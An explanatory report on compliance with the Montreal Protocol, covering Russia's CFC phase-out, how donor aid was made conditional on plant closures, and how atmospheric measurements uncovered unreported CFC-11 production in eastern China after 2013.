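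As the secretariat described it, the practice covers only a single objector. If Belarus or Ukraine had sided with Russia over the amended text, the meeting would probably have had to vote or reopen the negotiations. Separating the cases had made them less likely to side with Russia, because both countries had already accepted the decisions on their own cases.

Russia said that the decision amounted to a revision of the treaty and could lead to further breaches. It reserved the right to reconsider how it would carry out the Protocol, but it did not withdraw. If it had left, Russia would have lost its legal CFC sales to developing countries and faced bans on products containing CFCs. It also depended on the goodwill of the industrialised countries that supported the Protocol, and it could not challenge the restriction at the World Trade Organization because it had not yet joined.

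### The other four countries

The Parties settled the cases of Poland and Bulgaria with little argument. The technical experts had expected Poland to be about two years late, but the Parties accepted its assurance that it would probably comply in 1996. They noted only that Poland might have trouble finding substitutes, and asked it to report any doubts. Bulgaria also expected difficulties, but it made no controlled substances, and the Committee was satisfied with the steps it was taking. Neither country had to limit its exports or submit a new plan.

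Belarus and Ukraine were in a harder position, since they relied on Russian supplies and had no recycling plants. The Parties recommended aid for them on much the same conditions as Russia's. Belarus also had to submit its national phase-out programme by the end of 1995, and said it would try to pay what it owed to the Multilateral Fund. The export ban had little effect on the two countries, because they had hardly anything to export except what they bought from Russia.

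The later record shows how much harder the Russian case was. The table uses UNEP's list of the Committee's lasting recommendations up to 2000.

| Country | Delay expected in August 1995 | Committee meetings with a recommendation on the country | Later decisions by the Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | about 2 years | 3 | none listed |
| Bulgaria | about 2 years | 3 | 1999 |
| Ukraine | about 4 years | 4 | 1998 |
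| Belarus | about 4 years | 5 | 1998 |
| Russia | about 4 years | 11 | 1996, 1997, 1998 |

### Russia after the deadline

Russia cooperated more than its protest in Vienna had suggested. In February 1996 its environment minister reaffirmed the country's commitment to the treaty and reported new restrictions on exports, with licences meant to stop CIS countries from reselling Russian goods. In March the Committee recognised that Russia was now in breach, but credited it with important steps towards compliance. It recommended that the GEF consider further help favourably, and sent Russia another set of questions. The GEF then made its next round of payments conditional on satisfactory answers.

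Later that year, the Meeting of the Parties formally found in UNEP's *Decision VIII/25* that Russia had been in non-compliance in 1996, based on Russia's own submissions and statements. The Parties also noted that Russia had made considerable progress. They attached no new penalty to the finding and kept the aid conditional. Russia had hoped to earn foreign currency from its recycling plants, but the Parties told it to use them as much as possible for its own needs, so that it would make fewer new CFCs.

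The same decision required Russia to report its trade for 1996 in much more detail, including each substance traded, whether it was new or used, who supplied it, who received it and on what terms. Some of the trading partners Russia named then clarified their side of the transactions. This let the Committee partly check the trade Russia declared, but not smuggled gas or what the plants produced.

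A year later the Parties effectively settled what the export paragraph meant. UNEP's *Decision IX/31* notes that since July 1996 Russia had exported controlled substances only to Article 5 countries and CIS members, "as per decision VII/18". Russia and the other Parties therefore read the paragraph as banning sales to other industrialised countries but still allowing sales to developing countries. Werksman and Victor had been right that the text was ambiguous, but Russia applied the ban anyway, about seven months late. Some industrialised countries had imported small quantities from Russia during 1996.

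The Parties expected Russia to be in breach again in 1997 and still recommended that the GEF help it. They adopted another decision on Russia in 1998, and the Committee was still making recommendations about it at the end of the decade. This fits the delay of about four years that Kuijpers had predicted. The case could not end until Russia stopped making CFCs, and by 1996 it was clear that closing the plants would cost more than the GEF was likely to provide.

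## What ended CFC production in Russia?

Russian plants kept making CFCs and halons until the end of 2000, almost five years after the CFC deadline. Two foreign programmes helped pay for the phase-out. A Global Environment Facility (GEF) project paid Russian companies to stop using the chemicals, and the World Bank's Special Initiative for ODS (ozone-depleting substances) Production Closure paid the producers to shut their plants permanently.

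### The GEF's three tranches

In spring 1996 the GEF approved up to $60 million for Russia in three tranches, with the World Bank managing the project. Before each of the last two tranches, the Bank had to report on progress and submit a new list of investments. According to the GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2010), the GEF also made its financing depend on the Implementation Committee's approval.

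The Committee had recommended further help for Russia in March 1996, shortly before the GEF approved the project. The second tranche followed in 1998. That year Russia promised the other Parties to end the production and consumption of CFCs and halons by 1 June 2000. The GEF's Council approved the third tranche in May 1999. The figures in the table come from the World Bank's completion report for the project, *Russia Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phaseout Project* (2004).

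| Tranche | Planned in 1996 | Paid by 2004 | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $8.6 million | $6.3 million | one aerosol factory |
| Second | $35.0 million | $18.8 million | three aerosol factories and a maker of commercial refrigeration equipment |
| Third | $16.4 million | $27.2 million | 31 projects, mostly in refrigeration repair, and the closure of CFC and halon plants |

Most of this money went to companies that used CFCs. The World Bank tested whether each company could survive in a market economy and expected it to pay part of the cost. Arnest, an aerosol maker in the North Caucasus, received $5.6 million, added $11 million of its own and stopped using 3,050 tonnes of CFCs a year. A refrigerator factory lost its place in the first tranche because it could not pay its share. Companies contributed $24.3 million in all, and the Russian government provided no direct financing.

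The original project did not cover CFC production, partly because the GEF was short of money. The World Bank later called this a significant gap. As long as Russian plants sold cheap CFCs, factories in Russia and the neighbouring countries it supplied had little reason to switch to alternatives. The Bank also concluded that the plants would keep meeting demand for CFCs unless somebody paid them to stop.

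### The Special Initiative

The World Bank raised most of the closure money from ten donor countries. They met in Moscow in October 1998 and agreed on the terms, which the World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999) sets out:

1. The producers' closure plans, and the procedures for checking them, had to pass a review by independent experts.
2. Russia had to sign a grant agreement with the World Bank.
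3. The Bank would pay 30 per cent of the compensation once every producer had signed its own agreement.
4. It would pay the other 70 per cent once independent inspectors had verified that every plant had closed permanently.

Seven companies took part, two in Volgograd and the others in Perm, St Petersburg, Kirovo-Chepetsk, Redkino and the Altai region. An equal split of the final cost of $26.2 million would have given each company about $1.1 million on signing and $2.6 million after the inspection.

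The second payment depended on all the plants closing, so one company that kept running would have cost the other six almost $16 million between them. This gave them a reason to pressure a rival that hesitated, or to report it. Without this condition, the last plant still open could have sold to all the customers of the closed ones. But the condition also meant that any one company could have held up the deal to demand more money. A legal ban on production reduced that risk, since a company that refused to sign would have lost its business anyway.

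The government's ban took effect in December 2000, about six months later than Russia had promised. The plants permanently closed their production lines by mid-2001, and the terms included five years of monitoring. All seven companies spent at least some of the compensation on new products, including CFC substitutes. One producer told the GEF Evaluation Office that the payment for giving up 6,124 tonnes of CFCs was appropriate, although the closure had upset the balance between the plant's chemicals and raised its running costs.

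Published figures for the GEF's share differ because they measure different things. The GEF set aside $5 million in 1998, approved $8.5 million in 1999 and paid $7.8 million, about 30 per cent of the total. It paid less than it had approved probably because the grant was fixed in the International Monetary Fund's accounting unit and exchange rates changed. The GEF Evaluation Office also counts $18 million from individual donor governments as GEF funding, which helps to explain why it lists $75.9 million for Russia when the GEF's own grant was $60 million.

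### The price of closing a plant

The World Bank estimates that the Special Initiative closed plants able to make 140,000 weighted tonnes a year. In their last year, the plants made only 28,975 weighted tonnes, about a fifth of that capacity. Donors paid $26.2 million, which is about $0.19 per kilogram of yearly capacity (the Bank rounds this to $0.20) and $0.90 per kilogram of output in the last year. The GEF calls the price per kilogram of capacity "remarkably" cost-effective.

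The lower price also depends on how much capacity the plants had. Down To Earth cites a United Nations figure of only 52,700 tonnes for 1996, which would raise the price to about $0.50 per kilogram. The two figures may differ because the World Bank weighted the chemicals by how much they damage the ozone layer and included halons, some of which do up to ten times as much damage as CFC-11.

Even $0.90 was not much for a producer. The plants' output in 2000 would have sold for about $58 million at $2 a kilogram, the Chinese price around 1997, so the compensation was worth less than six months of sales. The comparison is rough because a weighted tonne of halon contains much less than a tonne of chemical.

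China and India received far more from the Multilateral Fund, which agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants in stages by 2010. The Fund paid in yearly instalments, after auditors had checked the previous year's output against a falling limit. The auditors compared each plant's production records with its use of raw materials, above all carbon tetrachloride. If a country missed a target, the Fund could cut later payments. The audits covered only declared plants, and illegal CFC-11 production later appeared elsewhere in China.

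| Country | Payment | Yearly output used for comparison | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $82 million | about 22,600 tonnes (ceiling for 1999) | $3.63 |
| China | $150 million | 44,000 tonnes (1996) | $3.41 |
| Russia | $26.2 million | 28,975 weighted tonnes (2000) | $0.90 |
| Czech Republic | $0.2 million | about 2,000 weighted tonnes | $0.11 |

The Czech figure, from the GEF Evaluation Office, is hard to reconcile with the World Bank's belief that the Russian closure was the most cost-effective of its kind, at least when judged by output.

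Russia's weaker legal position probably explains part of the lower price. The Fund was paying China and India to give up years of lawful production, whereas most of what a Russian plant sold at home after 1995 broke the treaty. Russian plants were also mostly idle, while Chinese production was growing fast, so a Chinese owner had more profit to lose.

### How much did Russia produce?

Three sources give different figures for Russian production in 1990. The Russian statement that Werksman cites puts Russia's output of all ozone-depleting substances at 110,000 tonnes, out of 125,000 in the whole Soviet Union. The World Bank gives a peak of 118,000 metric tonnes for the same group of chemicals. *GEF EO Terminal Evaluation Review Form for OPS4*, Ranja's review of the World Bank's completion report, gives the highest figure, 198,000 tonnes, or 15 to 20 per cent of world production.

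Ranja doesn't explain how the 198,000 tonnes were counted. The figure is higher than the Russian one for the whole Soviet Union, so it can't be the plain weight of the same chemicals. It may be in weighted tonnes, since weighting raises a total that includes halons. In 1998, for example, Russian output was 12,070 tonnes by weight and 14,196 when weighted. But weighting alone could turn 118,000 tonnes into 198,000 only if Russia had made a great deal of halon, about 16,000 tonnes if it was all halon-2402, which counts at six times its weight.

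The sources agree better for later years. The table's 1995 figure is an estimate, calculated by dividing the $27.5 million that the World Bank had lined up in 1999 by its stated cost of $0.63 per kilogram of 1995 output.

| Year | Output in weighted tonnes |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 74,513 |
| 1995 | about 44,000 |
| 1998 | 14,196 |
| 1999 | 18,778 |
| 2000 | 28,975 |

Russian CFC output fell by about 90% between 1990 and 1998, whichever figure for 1990 is right. It then doubled in two years, just before the plants closed. An explanation of the closure has to account for both the fall and the later increase.

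### Economic collapse

Russia's economic slump explains most of the fall in its consumption of ozone-depleting substances, from 70,000 tonnes in 1990 to under 10,000 in 1998. Russian companies made about 3.5 million refrigerators in 1993 and fewer than 1.2 million in 1996. By early 1999 the GEF project had removed only 2,500 tonnes of yearly use, about 4 per cent of the drop. Some companies may have cut their use early because they expected a grant or a ban, but the slump began years before the GEF approved any money.

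But the slump did not close the plants. They kept most of their capacity and used more of it once conditions improved. The rouble fell from about 6 to the dollar at the end of 1997 to more than 20 a year later, which made Russian chemicals much cheaper for foreign buyers. The increase in output in 1999 and 2000 suggests that the slump alone was not enough to end production.

The recovery may look stronger than it was. The GEF Evaluation Office reports that Russia produced and stockpiled ozone-depleting substances after the GEF project began. Over the last two years of production, output above the 1998 level totalled about 19,000 weighted tonnes, or roughly two years of Russian consumption. Some of the rise was probably a response to the coming closure, and output might have fallen on its own once the stores were full. Nobody has published figures that separate stockpiling from exports and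 ordinary sales. But a plant that can double its output in two years can do so again, which is why the donors paid for permanent closure instead of waiting for output to fall.

### Conditional aid

The timing fits this explanation best. The producers stopped making CFCs when the ban took effect and the final payment was near, even though output had been rising. Aid wasn't the only cause, because the ban would have made CFC production illegal even without compensation. It is less clear whether the government would have enforced the ban in that case. Seven chemical companies in a weak economy would have lost a product and received nothing for it, and the government had put no money of its own into the phase-out.

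The conditions attached to the funding seem to have mattered as well as the money itself. The GEF bought new equipment for Altaivitaminy, a maker of medical aerosols, before the company had stopped using CFCs. The company installed the equipment after long delays, failed to pay its share of the conversion and kept using CFCs. By then the World Bank could only ask Russia to repay part of the grant. The CFC producers received most of their compensation after closing, so they would have lost it if they had kept producing. A single company is weak evidence, but it supports the donors' decision to hold back 70 per cent of the producers' compensation.

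Aid also removed much of the demand for CFC-11 and CFC-12, because the GEF converted the large aerosol factories. Smugglers might otherwise have met that demand after the closure. According to the World Bank, few of the aerosol companies would have survived without the project, but the Bank was judging its own work and had chosen companies it expected to survive.

### The export restriction

From July 1996, Russia exported only to developing countries and members of the CIS, following its reading of Decision VII/18. This restriction may have contributed to the fall in production of about 30,000 weighted tonnes between 1995 and 1998. Russia consumed only about 13,800 weighted tonnes in 1996, so much of the lost output had probably been exported.

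But Russian exporters may have lost more customers to China's growing production of cheap CFCs than to the restriction. Exporters willing to lie about a cargo's destination could also ignore the restriction.

The restriction did not end production. Output doubled while it was in force, and Russian plants could still sell to the two largest groups of legal customers. The restriction could have helped indirectly, since a plant with fewer places to sell its gas would accept less money to close. There is no evidence in the published terms that the companies or the donors reasoned this way.

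### Good standing with donors

Ranja describes Russia's change in these years from "a highly criticized country" to a respected participant. In 1999 the Parties chose the director of Russia's project office as president of their yearly meeting in Beijing. The office also prepared the Special Initiative and helped assemble Russia's reports to the secretariat, an improvement on 1995, when Russia had failed to produce reliable data.

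Russia's concern for its reputation is hard to separate from its wish for money, because it needed the Committee's approval to receive GEF funds. The years after the closure allow a rough test, since most of the money had been paid but Russia still had its reputation to protect. The government's interest declined in those years. Russia lost about $7.7 million of the GEF grant between 2001 and 2003 because of delays at the responsible ministry, although the World Bank had already approved sixteen projects that could have used the money. At the end of 2004, Russia was the last major industrialised country that had not ratified the later amendments to the Protocol. It ratified three of them in December 2005.

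These delays suggest that a small government office funded by the GEF cared more about Russia's standing than the rest of the government did. Concern for its standing can explain why Russia answered the Committee's questions and stayed in the treaty, but it is a less convincing explanation for why seven companies stopped making CFCs.

CFC production in Russia most plausibly ended because of the slump, the ban and the compensation together. The slump left the plants with so little business that closing them was cheap. The ban and the compensation then stopped the remaining production. The export restriction and Russia's concern for its reputation probably made the deal easier to reach.

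### What the GEF learned from its evaluation

The GEF Evaluation Office studied all 18 transition economies that the GEF had helped and made detailed visits to Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. It interviewed officials and companies and compared consumption before and after the GEF's projects. It concluded that the GEF's support had contributed to the phase-out.

Typically, economic output and consumption of ozone-depleting substances both fell before the GEF project began. Afterwards, the economy grew while consumption kept falling. The evaluators took this as one sign that GEF money had helped break the link between the two.

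Over the same period, however, the legal deadline passed in 1996, substitutes became cheaper, and several countries adopted European Union law as they prepared to join. Any of these changes could have reduced consumption while the economy grew. Consumption fell after the aid began, but a before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much it would have fallen without the aid.

The evaluators had hoped to compare countries that received aid with similar countries that did not, but by July 2008 only San Marino and Timor-Leste were still outside the Protocol. They also decided against a statistical analysis of changes over time, because consumption data were incomplete and most funding figures were not broken down by year. They filled some gaps with averages and warned that leaving out factors such as prices could have biased their results.

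The evaluators compared the four countries they visited with four that the Multilateral Fund had helped: Brazil, Egypt, Cameroon and Romania. The countries they visited took an average of 4.5 years to phase out the chemicals after funding began, compared with 17.3 years for the other four. But the other four had later deadlines, and the evaluators assumed that they would finish on time in 2010. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which fund worked better. If anything, it suggests that legal deadlines affected the pace more than money did, since both groups received money.

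Another weakness of the evaluation is that it counts reductions the GEF did not finance. In some cases the GEF had financed only 30 per cent of a country's reduction, but the calculation included all of it. Some companies in Russia and Ukraine failed the World Bank's test of financial health, refused to take it or never applied, and many of them later paid for their own conversion. Their conversions are evidence that the ban and the loss of supply could change behaviour without a grant.

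The evaluation gives inconsistent dates for the end of Russian CFC production. One chapter puts it before a GEF project that it says began in 1998. The chapter on Russia says that production mostly ended in 2000, which agrees with the World Bank's yearly figures. The same chapter adds that CFC production and use continued at a low level for medical aerosols and the aerospace industry, under yearly exemptions from the Parties.

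The evaluators also report that the closure of most Russian production "was considered to have reduced" the global illegal trade at the time. They give no volumes, so this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with smugglers' reliance on cheap Russian CFCs in the mid-1990s.

Companies in Russia told the evaluators that CFCs were still easy to buy there, in containers labeled as coming from China. Russia had 690 border checkpoints, and most customs officers had no training in these chemicals and no equipment to detect them. Buyers still wanted CFCs, partly because fitting a CFC compressor to an old refrigerator cost about half as much as buying a new refrigerator. Closing the Russian plants removed one source of smuggled CFCs, but Russia could become a market for CFCs smuggled in from other countries.

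### Help or punishment?

The Russian case bears on a dispute about why states keep their treaties. Chayes and Chayes, of what scholars call the managerial school, favour help and persistent questioning over punishment. They also argue that states now depend so much on international bodies that they want to remain members in good standing.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the enforcement school's reply in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). Like Victor, they think a good record of compliance proves little when treaties require only small changes. They call a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have without it. Each state has more to gain by cheating on a deep treaty, so deterring it takes a stronger punishment.

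In a simple version of their argument, G is what a state gains by breaking a commitment and L is what it expects to lose by doing so. The state complies as long as L is at least as large as G. A deeper commitment raises G, so L has to rise too. Help from other states can lower G by making compliance cheaper, and the managerial school focuses on this kind of help.

Much of the Russian case seems to fit Chayes and Chayes's account of compliance. Russia admitted its compliance problem in advance and lacked the money to solve it, and donors paid for much of the solution. The GEF Evaluation Office counts 38 decisions by the Parties on 15 transition economies. Many of these countries missed their agreed dates, but the office reports that the Parties never applied sanctions to any of them.

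That last statement depends on what counts as a sanction, since Russia had described the export restriction as one. The threat to withhold aid also worked much like a penalty, as it had with Mauritania. A company that kept making CFCs would have lost most of its compensation, and a government that stopped cooperating would have risked losing the next GEF tranche. Downs and his co-authors could fairly argue that L was above zero throughout.

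They could also say that the commitment had become shallow by the time Russia met it. If the plants earned a profit of $0.20 per kilogram, they would have made $5.8 million a year at the output of 2000, and the compensation would have covered four and a half years of profit. At full capacity they would have made $28 million a year, and the same compensation would have covered less than one year. The slump had lowered G far more than any donor could have, so the case can't show that the same mix of aid and mild pressure would have closed a thriving industry.

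The enforcement school also has trouble explaining the case. Russia closed its plants even though the treaty allowed it to keep producing CFCs for developing countries for another nine years. It gave up that right for a modest sum, without a threat of serious punishment. Russia also stayed in the Protocol after its defeat in Vienna, and reported more to the Committee than before.

Russia received aid and faced penalties from the beginning, so supporters of either school can claim the result. A fair test would need a similar country that received aid without conditions, or faced penalties without aid. The government's declining interest after 2001 suggests that its cooperation depended partly on future payments. But the donors had to maintain the incentive only until the production capacity was gone. The closed plants did not reopen when the payments stopped, because restarting them would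 have required new investment in a banned product.

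## How was hidden CFC-11 production discovered?

Every country was supposed to stop making CFCs for ordinary uses by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. China had shut its declared plants early, under its audited agreement with the Multilateral Fund. In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2013. They used air samples from remote places such as Hawaii and the South Pole.

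### How do air samples reveal emissions?

CFC-11 has no natural source, and its breakdown in the stratosphere removes only about 2 per cent of it from the air each year, according to the Associated Press (2018). The amount in the air therefore follows a simple balance:

yearly change = emissions − (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)

Stations measure how much CFC-11 is in the atmosphere and how that amount changes. Scientists know the gas's lifetime from atmospheric chemistry, so they can calculate emissions from these measurements. If emissions stopped completely, the amount would fall by about 2 per cent a year. It falls more slowly because old foam and refrigeration equipment keep leaking the gas still inside them, which scientists call the bank. As the bank empties, emissions should shrink and the amount should fall faster.

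The table applies the balance to two periods. The calculation uses a CFC-11 lifetime of 57.5 years, from *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018), and an assumed weight of about 24,000 tonnes for each part per trillion of CFC-11 in the atmosphere.

| | 2002–2012 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount in the air | 6.0 million tonnes | 5.6 million tonnes |
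| Destroyed each year | 104,000 tonnes | 97,000 tonnes |
| Measured yearly decline | 0.85%, or 51,000 tonnes | 0.5%, or 28,000 tonnes |
| Emissions needed to balance | 53,000 tonnes | 69,000 tonnes |

In the second period, sunlight destroyed 97,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, but the amount in the air fell by only 28,000 tonnes a year, so emissions must have added 69,000 tonnes a year. The results are close to the estimates Montzka's team published using more detailed models.

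CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime is uncertain, with a best estimate of 52 years and a range of 43 to 67, but this affects the estimated emission levels more than the rise between them. With a lifetime of 52 years, emissions come to about 64,000 and 80,000 tonnes. Both levels are higher, but the rise is almost the same.

A change in CFC-11's atmospheric lifetime would be a more serious problem. If emissions had stayed at 53,000 tonnes, the slower decline would mean the atmosphere was destroying only 81,000 tonnes a year, equivalent to a lifetime of 69 years. Stratospheric circulation varies from year to year, so the scientists had to show that it could not explain the whole slowdown.

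### The unexpected rise

NOAA collects air in flasks about once a week at 12 remote sites, and instruments at six sites also measure it several times a day. Montzka and colleagues found the slowdown in all three measurement systems they compared. They then calculated emissions with a model that divides the atmosphere into three boxes, one for the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere.

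Emissions averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012, and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016. The rise was 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000, or about 25 per cent. (The uncertainties here and below are one standard deviation, which means there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true value lies within the range.)

The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres helped distinguish new emissions from changes in atmospheric circulation. Factories release most CFC-11 in the north, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so the north always has slightly more. After 2012 this difference grew by half. The team also simulated the atmosphere in three dimensions with real weather data. Whenever they held emissions constant after 2012, the simulated difference did not grow.

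The same simulations showed that circulation could account for part of the slowdown, and that the true rise might be as little as half the first estimate. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) later corrected for circulation year by year and again found a rise of 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 7,000, this time between 2008–2012 and 2014–2018.

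Measurements at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii gave a first hint of where the CFC-11 was coming from. Every autumn, winds carry polluted air there from eastern Asia, including industrial gases such as HCFC-22. After 2012, the level of CFC-11 began to rise and fall with these gases, which suggested that it was now coming from the same region.

Leaks from the bank, which held about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008, could explain the extra gas only if the share escaping each year had doubled in 15 years. Demolition of old buildings would have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, but American emissions were falling. Some chemical plants make CFC-11 by accident, but the team expected the amounts to be small and the plants to capture most of it. The team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

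The method detects only large breaches. Measurement uncertainty alone made the estimate of a single year's global emissions uncertain by 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes, and atmospheric circulation added to that. A plant that emitted an extra thousand tonnes a year would have gone undetected.

### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Remote stations can measure the global average of CFC-11, but they are too far from any factory to locate one. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used stations much closer to the suspected source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Rigby told Science News, in *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, that stations outside Asia showed signs of falling regional emissions. At the two Asian stations, CFC-11 spiked whenever polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012.

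The team traced the plumes with computer models that use weather data to simulate how pollution travels, as the scientists explain in Dialogue Earth. They compared the simulations with the measured spikes to estimate how much CFC-11 each area had released. Emissions from eastern mainland China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, according to Nature Asia's summary of the study. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

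The increase from eastern China accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Nobody has located the source of the rest, which is roughly 5,000 to 8,000 tonnes a year if the global rise was 13,000. The two stations detect emissions only from the eastern part of the mainland, home to about 35 per cent of China's population, so the missing gas could have come from elsewhere in China or from another country with no station nearby. The global rise may also have been smaller than it appeared. If changes in atmospheric circulation accounted for half of the apparent rise, eastern China alone could explain the remainder.

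### What the foam makers said

The Environmental Investigation Agency found users of CFC-11 before atmospheric scientists had published where the emissions came from. Its researchers posed as buyers to approach Chinese foam companies and traders, and published the results in July 2018, less than two months after the first NOAA paper. The agency reports that 18 of the 21 companies its researchers interviewed confirmed using CFC-11. The companies were spread over ten provinces and used the gas as a blowing agent, which expands liquid plastic into rigid polyurethane foam for building insulation.

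The motive was commercial. Producers and traders said that CFC-11 made better foam and cost less than the legal alternatives, according to a summary of the agency's *Blowing It* (2018). Smugglers in the 1990s made money because the ban had raised the price of CFC-12, but foam makers in China could save money by using CFC-11 even without a black-market premium.

Sellers told the investigators that most of the country's rigid-foam industry used CFC-11. That claim is weaker than the companies' statements about their own factories, because the 21 companies were not a random sample and sellers had reason to reassure nervous buyers that the practice was common. But there was other evidence that foam makers were using CFC-11. *Tip of the Iceberg* (2018) reported that independent laboratory tests found it in foam samples supplied by some of the companies. New York Times reporters reached similar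 conclusions. Environmental officials in Shandong had also warned in a 2016 report that the foam industry was still using a large volume of illegally produced CFC-11.

That warning came two years before the NOAA paper. Some local officials therefore knew about the problem, but the other Parties did not learn of it through the treaty's reporting system.

### How much did the plants make?

Production was much larger than the rise in emissions, because much of the gas stays in the foam at first. Montzka and colleagues cite industry estimates that 4 to 10 per cent escapes during production and 17 to 50 per cent while the foam is being made. So about 20 to 55 of every 100 tonnes produced reach the air early on, and the rest leaks out over decades.

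The rise of 13,000 tonnes also understates the extra emissions, because without new production, emissions should have fallen after 2010 as the bank emptied. Compared with that expected fall, the excess was 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018. The researchers estimate that this required hidden production averaging 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. By comparison, all developing countries together reported making less than 50,000 tonnes a year at their peak in the late 1990s.

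Even the low estimate implies an industry that the treaty's checks had missed for years. Governments reported almost no production, auditors checked only declared plants, and gas that a Chinese factory sold to a Chinese foam maker never appeared in customs records. The air measurements revealed the breach because they did not depend on what the producers or their government disclosed. Regulators could use this method to enforce a quota on chip production only if secret production left a comparable signal.

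The atmospheric measurements could not identify the factories, however. China's inspections in late 2018 and 2019 found few of them, and far less production than the measurements implied. Either most of the plants had already closed or moved, or the inspectors missed them.

### China's crackdown and the fall in emissions

The Chinese government began a nationwide enforcement campaign soon after the July 2018 report, and by November it had shut at least one illegal CFC-11 factory, according to *Tip of the Iceberg*. The China Plastics Processing Industry Association called on companies to boycott illegal blowing agents, as the Environmental Investigation Agency noted in a statement. China's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings about the eastern provinces, but it agreed to set up a monitoring network and increase penalties, HVAC&R News reports in *Has China halted illegal production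 of CFC-11?*

Montzka and colleagues found that CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. A second measurement network, independent of NOAA, also showed the faster decline in concentrations. The difference in concentration between the hemispheres shrank, and at Mauna Loa CFC-11 no longer rose and fell with other Asian pollution. All this happened before the pandemic slowed industry in early 2020.

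A companion study, again based on measurements from Gosan and Hateruma, found that eastern China's annual emissions were about 10,000 (± 3,000) tonnes lower in 2019 than in 2014–2017. This was about 60 (± 30) per cent of the global fall, so other regions probably cut their emissions too, though nobody knows which.

The national campaign probably helped to end the trade, but it may not have started the decline in emissions. According to the same study, emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, had also been higher than expected in eastern China after 2013, and they declined one to two years before those of CFC-11. This suggests that production was already dropping in 2017 or early 2018, before the NOAA paper appeared.

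The table shows how long each step took, counting from 2013.

| Step | Date | Time since emissions began to rise |
|---|---|---|
| Shandong officials warn of illegal CFC-11 | 2016 | about 3 years |
| NOAA's team publishes the global rise | May 2018 | about 5 years |
| Environmental Investigation Agency reports on foam makers | July 2018 | about 5 years |
| Rigby's team traces part of the rise to eastern China | 2019 | about 6 years |
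| Emissions are back near the 2008–2012 level | 2019 | about 6 years |
| Two teams publish the decline | February 2021 | about 8 years |

Ruling out other causes took up much of the five-year delay before the first paper. When Montzka presented the uneven decline at a scientific conference in 2016, the title of his talk still included variations in air transport or loss as a possible explanation.

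By then much of the gas was already in buildings. Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank by the start of 2020, and nobody is likely to recover most of it. The effect on the ozone layer should still be small if production has ended. The hidden output would add less than 60 parts per trillion to the chlorine in the atmosphere, compared with about 300 by 2100 if emissions had continued at their 2002–2016 average. Montzka told CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, that this was "a major test of the Montreal Protocol, and it appears to have passed".

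Some production may have continued. Emissions in 2019 could still have been 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above the expected level, because nobody knows exactly how fast the old bank leaks.

### What did the Parties do?

The Parties discussed the NOAA findings at a working-group meeting in July 2018. At their yearly meeting in Quito that November, they adopted Decision XXX/3 on unexpected emissions of CFC-11, and in 2019 they adopted another decision on the treaty's institutions. They asked their scientific and technical panels, the secretariat and the Multilateral Fund to study what had happened and how to prevent it.

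The non-compliance procedure seems to have played no part. The decisions that the Environmental Investigation Agency lists as the Parties' response cover emissions, monitoring and institutions, but not China's compliance. As in the early years, a case normally begins with a government's own figures, and China had not reported any excess production. Another Party could have filed a complaint, but China was already investigating and closing factories, and a formal accusation might have ended its cooperation. North Korea, by contrast, reported its own excess HCFC production and lost its right to trade.

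In 2019 the secretariat wrote a note for the Implementation Committee on illegal production and trade, and on possible gaps in the procedure. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025) summarises four matters that the Parties have either never defined or never treated as compliance issues:

- illegal production, because the Committee considers only reported production above a limit
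- illegal trade, apart from trade with non-Parties
- illegal consumption, including the diversion of gas that a plant made for an exempt use
- polyols, liquid ingredients for foam that may already contain a blowing agent

The gap on illegal consumption matters because CFCs used as raw material for other chemicals are exempt. In 2023 factories reported making 222,190 tonnes of CFCs, 99.7 per cent of it for this use. The agency calculates that the 2023 total was 50 per cent more than total CFC production in 1998. Inspectors therefore can't treat every working CFC plant as illegal, and have to follow the CFCs to their final use.

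The secretariat also compared the Protocol with twelve other international regimes. Under the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement on climate change, outside technical experts review what governments report, but the Montreal Protocol has no such check. Most of the other regimes' committees are larger, and many have members who serve as experts instead of representing their governments. In 1998, the Parties agreed to review their non-compliance procedure again by the end of 2003. In 2002, they failed to agree on a proposal to strengthen it, and they have not reviewed it since.

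Progress has been easier on monitoring, which doesn't require anyone to accuse a government. Ray Weiss, a leader of the second measurement network, said in a University of Bristol press release (2021) that the Parties were taking steps to expand measurements in key regions. The Parties adopted decisions on atmospheric monitoring in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 they asked for a list of possible station sites and ways to pay for them, and in 2024, six years after the discovery, they started a process to evaluate the sites.

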